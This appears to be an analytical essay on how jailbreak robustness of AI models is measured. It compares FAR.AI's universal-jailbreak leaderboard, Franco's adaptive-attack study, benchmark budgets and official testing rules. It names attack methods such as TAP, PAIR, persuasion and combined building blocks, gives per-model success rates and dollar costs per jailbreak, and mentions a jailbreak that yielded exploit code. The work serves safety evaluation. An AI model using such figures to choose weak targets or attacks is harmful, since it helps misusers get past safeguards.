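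That average is small because larger errors in both directions offset each other. The typical gap was 5.7 points, and errors ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high. The system made an extra repair attempt only when a rate came out more than ten points too low, which would tend to push the average up.

Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and the same judge. Against GPT-5.1, the attacks' success rates ranged from 0% to 94%. The best type of attack varied by model.

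| Type of attack | ASR on GPT-4 | ASR on GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tries several independent versions of a prompt | 45.0% | 50.9% |
| Revises the prompt after seeing the model's answers | 71.5% | 26.8% |

GPT-4 would look slightly safer than GPT-5.1 if a standard used only the first type of attack, and far more vulnerable if it used only the second. A standard therefore needs several types of attack, or whoever sets it will decide the ranking by choosing a single type.

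Comparisons between attacks are less reliable than comparisons between models, because each attack ran with the settings from its original paper. Sixteen of the 30 attacks build a prompt once, while at least one of the others can make up to 20 attempts. Fang and colleagues include a comparison by token use as a supplement and leave how to select attacks under a budget to future work.

*Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, introduces a jailbreak benchmark. Its main measure, the Resilience Gap, is a model's safety score under normal conditions minus its score under attack. The gap can mislead readers who don't see both scores. A model that falls from 95% safe to 80% has a gap of 15 points, and one that falls from 70% to 60% has a gap of 10, although the first is safer in both conditions. The gap also depends on how strong the attacks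 are, so two gaps are comparable only if the attacks and their budgets match.

The simplest common standard is a single attempt. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses it to compare how well 54 models resist jailbreaks about biological weapons. In early December 2026, the chance of a successful attack was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. The comparison is fair for an attacker who tries once, but it can't show how quickly either model would fail under repeated attempts.

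### FAR.AI's minimum standard

In July 2026, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which a model should resist readily available jailbreaks that seek help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. FAR.AI based the standard on defences that leading developers already use, so a model that fails lacks protection its developer could have added. Because the standard sets only a minimum, a model that passes may still have other weaknesses.

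The *AI Security Leaderboard* describes how FAR.AI tested models against this standard. The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. These blocks can form more than 100 million combinations. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500 by hand.

FAR.AI first tested each combination on eight requests in each of five subjects. If a combination worked on at least half of the requests in a subject, it moved on to 24 new requests in that subject, and then to the full set of 72. FAR.AI called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one subject.

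| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The raw counts understate the effect of skill, because the expert's list was half as long as the random one. Per combination, the expert was about 12 times as successful as random selection against Grok and 26 times against Gemini. But the two methods agreed closely on which subjects were easy to attack, so the expert mostly exploited the same weak subjects more effectively. A standard that fixed the building blocks and the number of combinations, but let each tester choose the combinations, could still produce very different results for the same model.

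### What the dollar figures mean

FAR.AI divided its spending on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks the search found. This gave about $58 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures exclude the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit, so they apply only to an attacker who already has it.

A more elaborate calculation discounts nearly identical jailbreaks and includes the cost of checking each promising one on about 100 requests. The total is then $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the subject. Skipping the quick first check and testing every combination in full would cost $719 to $954 for Grok and about $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.

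Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini under each of these methods, but the order of the subjects depended more on the method. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyberattacks as Grok's weakest subject, at $24 per jailbreak. In the more elaborate calculation, cyberattacks are the most expensive of the four subjects in which FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak. The dollar figures are therefore better for comparing models than for deciding which subject most needs protection.

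Where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, it reports a lower bound of about $14,200, because calculating an estimate would require dividing by zero. The bound uses the same reasoning as the 3/n rule for a test with no successes. After 1,000 randomly chosen combinations fail, up to 0.3% of all combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. With more than 100 million combinations, that could be over 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

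The $14,200 is also a bound on the average cost, not on what every attacker would spend. If the true average were exactly $14,200 and each combination had the same chance of working, an attacker would have about a 7% chance of succeeding within the first $1,000 spent. Because the bound is the same wherever FAR.AI found nothing, it can't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, but errors by the automatic judges make that result less convincing. When people checked a sample of answers, they found that the judges had missed 33% of the real successes in biology. If the judges missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, even one that always worked would score 67%, below the threshold for counting as universal. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, since ten biology jailbreaks did pass the threshold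 against the older Grok 4.3. The companies' filters also blocked most plain biology requests to Grok 4.5 and Gemini before the model could answer, so at least some of the protection was real.

The test used only static attacks. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to the target, because running them for so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. It acknowledges that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. The standard is therefore least informative about the two models that passed.

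### Two verdicts on Claude Fable 5

Another test of Fable 5 seems to contradict FAR.AI's result. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports hundreds of thousands of attempts against Anthropic models and concludes that even the best-tested models remain "reliably breakable" under sustained automated attack.

| | *AI Security Leaderboard* | Franco |
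|---|---|---|
| Requests | 360 about weapons and cyberattacks | 7,826 in ten categories, from hate speech to cybersecurity |
| Attacks | 1,500 static combinations | Static disguises, persuasion and two adaptive attacks |
| Meaning of success | One jailbreak works on at least 75% of requests in a subject | At least four of five AI judges call an answer harmful |
| Result for Fable 5 | No universal jailbreak | 620 harmful answers |

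The different definitions explain much of the contrast. Franco's strongest attack on Fable 5 was the adaptive attack TAP, which succeeded on 393 of the 7,826 requests (5.0%). TAP could write a new prompt for each request, while a universal jailbreak has to work repeatedly. Fable 5's weakest subcategory was misinformation, where 21.7% of attempts by TAP and a persuasion attack succeeded. That is far below the 75% that FAR.AI requires, so Fable 5 would also pass if FAR.AI's threshold were applied to Franco's results.

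FAR.AI's data show that a model can pass without refusing every request. As a baseline, the team sent each of the 360 requests ten times without any jailbreak. Fable 5 gave no harmful answers. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a harmful answer to one of the requests, yet it has no universal jailbreak on the leaderboard.

Results also depend on which subjects are tested. The two tests overlap most clearly in cybersecurity, where their results for Fable 5 are nearly the same. TAP succeeded on only 0.6% of Franco's cybersecurity requests, and persuasion on none. Most of Fable 5's failures were in other categories, such as misinformation and child safety, which FAR.AI didn't test.

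Claude Opus 4.8 is a better case for examining how the definition of success and the method of attack affect results. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in cybersecurity either, but TAP succeeded on 11.4% of Franco's cybersecurity requests, and PAIR, another adaptive attack, succeeded on 18.5% of the requests it was used on. The definition of success, the adaptive attacks, and easier requests could each explain some of the difference. To separate these effects, someone would have to run the same adaptive attack on both sets of requests and score the results by both definitions.

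Static attacks almost never worked against Fable 5 in either test. Franco confirmed only 17 successes in 46,956 attempts with fixed disguises, or 0.04%. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 5.0% for TAP, because a static attempt is one prompt and a TAP attempt is a whole search. An attempt with PAIR could involve up to 96 prompts. But even if all 17 static successes were on different requests, the six disguises together would have worked on only about 0.2% of the 7,826 requests.

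The number of judges who must agree also changes the size of Franco's result. Over TAP and persuasion combined, Fable 5's rate was 4.5% when one judge was enough, 2.7% when four had to agree and 0.8% when all five did. It was the most robust of the three models at every threshold. Opus 4.8 did worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two judges were enough, but better when three or more had to agree.

Fable 5 also answered only 56% of these attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the answered attempts, TAP succeeded about equally often on the two models, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's advantage against TAP comes from refusing to engage. This would matter if Anthropic relaxed the filters, but an attacker who gets no answer has still failed, so the overall success rate better measures what someone can get from the current model.

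The US government applied a third definition of success in June 2026. According to the security company F5 (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a technique that got Fable 5 to point out a few known software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The government's export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. Anthropic objected that a narrow, non-universal jailbreak shouldn't lead to a recall. The restrictions ended on 30 June after Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

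FAR.AI's definition wouldn't count the Amazon jailbreak if it worked on only a few kinds of request, while Franco's could count each harmful answer it produced. Neither definition takes full account of how much an answer helps the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, has proposed a system that rates jailbreaks by what the attacker gains, how widely they work and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*). The ratings resemble the severity scores that security teams give to software flaws. They would help people discuss the same jailbreak in the same terms, but they wouldn't show how hard anyone had searched for other jailbreaks.

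### What official texts ask for

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to match what relevant misusers could realistically do, for instance by adjusting computation, tools and fine-tuning. Because this requirement sets no fixed budget, it can keep up with new techniques, but two companies could both follow it and still run tests of very different strength.

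The UK AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating safeguards also don't set a level of attack effort, since the developer specifies which attackers it is concerned about. A developer worried about casual users and another worried about well-funded groups could both follow the principles and produce results that aren't directly comparable.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* puts more weight on reporting. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, wants developers to report in a standard form how easily someone can bypass their safeguards and how the model performs afterwards. It also wants separate results for each major way of offering a model, because a single result would hide differences between versions. For example, a company may give approved scientists a version with weaker filters.

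GovAI also proposes stricter safeguards as a model becomes more helpful for biological misuse, and sketches "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker. These levels could replace an open-ended duty to report with a common testing budget. If one level covered a novice and another a skilled group, developers could test against the same two attackers. Someone would still have to decide how many hours, attempts and dollars each attacker gets.

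### How large does a common budget have to be?

For capability tests, AISI is working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra computation still lets a model solve harder tasks. A budget is large enough when increasing it no longer helps the model solve harder tasks.

Suppose a model solves 50 of 70 tasks with 10 million tokens each, 56 with 50 million, and the same 56 with 100 million. The minimum informative budget would be between 10 and 50 million tokens. But the testers would have to pay for the 100-million-token runs to find this out. AISI is therefore also working on ways to estimate the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

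The right budget also depends on the tasks. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. A limit of 10 million tokens might therefore be ample for short exercises but far too low for a week-long project. On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing software, one recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress that earlier models couldn't.

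A model that has stopped improving may also improve again with a different set-up. McFadyen and colleagues warn that weak gains in their study are specific to their protocol, and that other tools or ways of using the tokens might produce larger ones. A minimum informative budget therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, tasks and scaffold, and testers need to check it again if they change any of these.

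AISI's work on these budgets concerns capability tests, but safeguard testers could use a similar rule and continue until further attempts no longer get the model to comply with any more of the test requests. However, one attack can stop making progress while another would succeed. Best-of-N failed against the SAGE defence, for example, but CodeAttack got through. Testers would need to see several kinds of attack level off before they could conclude that the result reflects more than the limit of one method.

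They would also have to keep searching well after progress seems to slow. In Franco's tests, about half of TAP's apparent successes against Fable 5 came at the first of three steps, which Franco takes as a sign that deeper searches bring diminishing returns. But those searches always ended after three steps, so they can't show what would happen at the tenth. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the attackers were still winning new contests when they reached their limit of 15 rounds.

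### Developers can prepare for a known test

Once a test affects sales or regulation, developers have a reason to train their models to pass it. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require its minimum standard when they buy AI systems. That would encourage weaker developers to add missing defences, but they could also add filters that recognise the building blocks of FAR.AI's attacks and little else. FAR.AI notes that companies already patch widely shared jailbreaks, which is why its team adapted most of them instead of copying them.

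Testers can keep part of the test secret. Gray Swan doesn't publish the items in its benchmarks, Scale Labs adds a private set of prompts to its public ones, and FAR.AI held back some of its attacks. Comparing public and hidden attacks can also show what a developer has fixed. Suppose both kinds succeed 40% of the time, and an update lowers the success rate of the public ones to 2%. If the rate for the hidden ones falls to 5%, the developer has probably fixed the underlying weakness. If it falls only to 35%, the developer has mostly defended against the specific attacks that were public.

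With a closed model, though, the attacks don't stay hidden for long. Testers have to send them through the developer's service, which may record them. FAR.AI also gave the companies an unredacted version of its findings before publication so that they could improve their safeguards. Sharing the findings was responsible, but the same attacks may make a model look safer than it is in the next test. Testers need new hidden attacks for each round, about as difficult as the old ones.

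### Fixed budgets and attacks go out of date

A test that was hard last year may be easy for this year's attackers, because they have better helper models and can make more attempts. Xander Davies of the AI Security Institute says in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that attackers and defenders develop together, and that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve.

The usual answer is to revise the test on a schedule. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard with major releases and to add stronger attacks to later versions of the standard. Gray Swan gets new attacks from public contests. In the contest it held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4% against the least resistant.

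Each revision makes old and new results harder to compare. Between two rounds of the study, Franco replaced the model that wrote the attacks with a newer one. TAP and persuasion attacks together succeeded 2.7% of the time against Fable 5, which faced the old attacker, and 8.2% of the time against Fable 5.1, which faced the new one. Some of that rise could come from the change of attacker. Franco argues that a stronger attacker can't explain the whole pattern, because TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, but is more certain of the direction of the overall change than of its size.

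Franco acknowledges that retesting Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question. A standard could require that, at every revision, at least one old model be tested against both the old and the new attacks. For closed models, this would work only if developers kept the old versions available.

### A pass may look like a certificate

FAR.AI calls its standard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", but a buyer or minister who sees a zero on a leaderboard may miss that caveat. Even a correct result can mislead if people apply it to the next version of a model. Persuasion succeeded on 0.4% of requests to Fable 5 but 7.6% of those to Fable 5.1. The attacker also changed between the two tests, so the exact increase is uncertain, but a company that relied on the older result could still have badly misjudged the newer model.

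A standard can make this mistake less likely by specifying how testers word a pass. Instead of "secure", FAR.AI's result could read "No universal jailbreak of Fable 5 found among 1,000 random combinations of known static techniques in July 2026; up to 0.3% of such combinations could still work." This wording is less useful for advertising, but it gives readers the version, date, kind of attack and limit of the evidence.

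Testers can avoid some of the problems of a fixed budget by reporting how the success rate changes with the number of attempts. A standard might require success rates after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, using a common set of attacks and at least one adaptive attacker. If 1,000 attempts later became too few, a revised standard could add 10,000 and keep the earlier numbers. Readers could then compare a model tested in 2026 with one tested in 2028 at every number of attempts reported for both, provided that the testers ran the same attacks on both.
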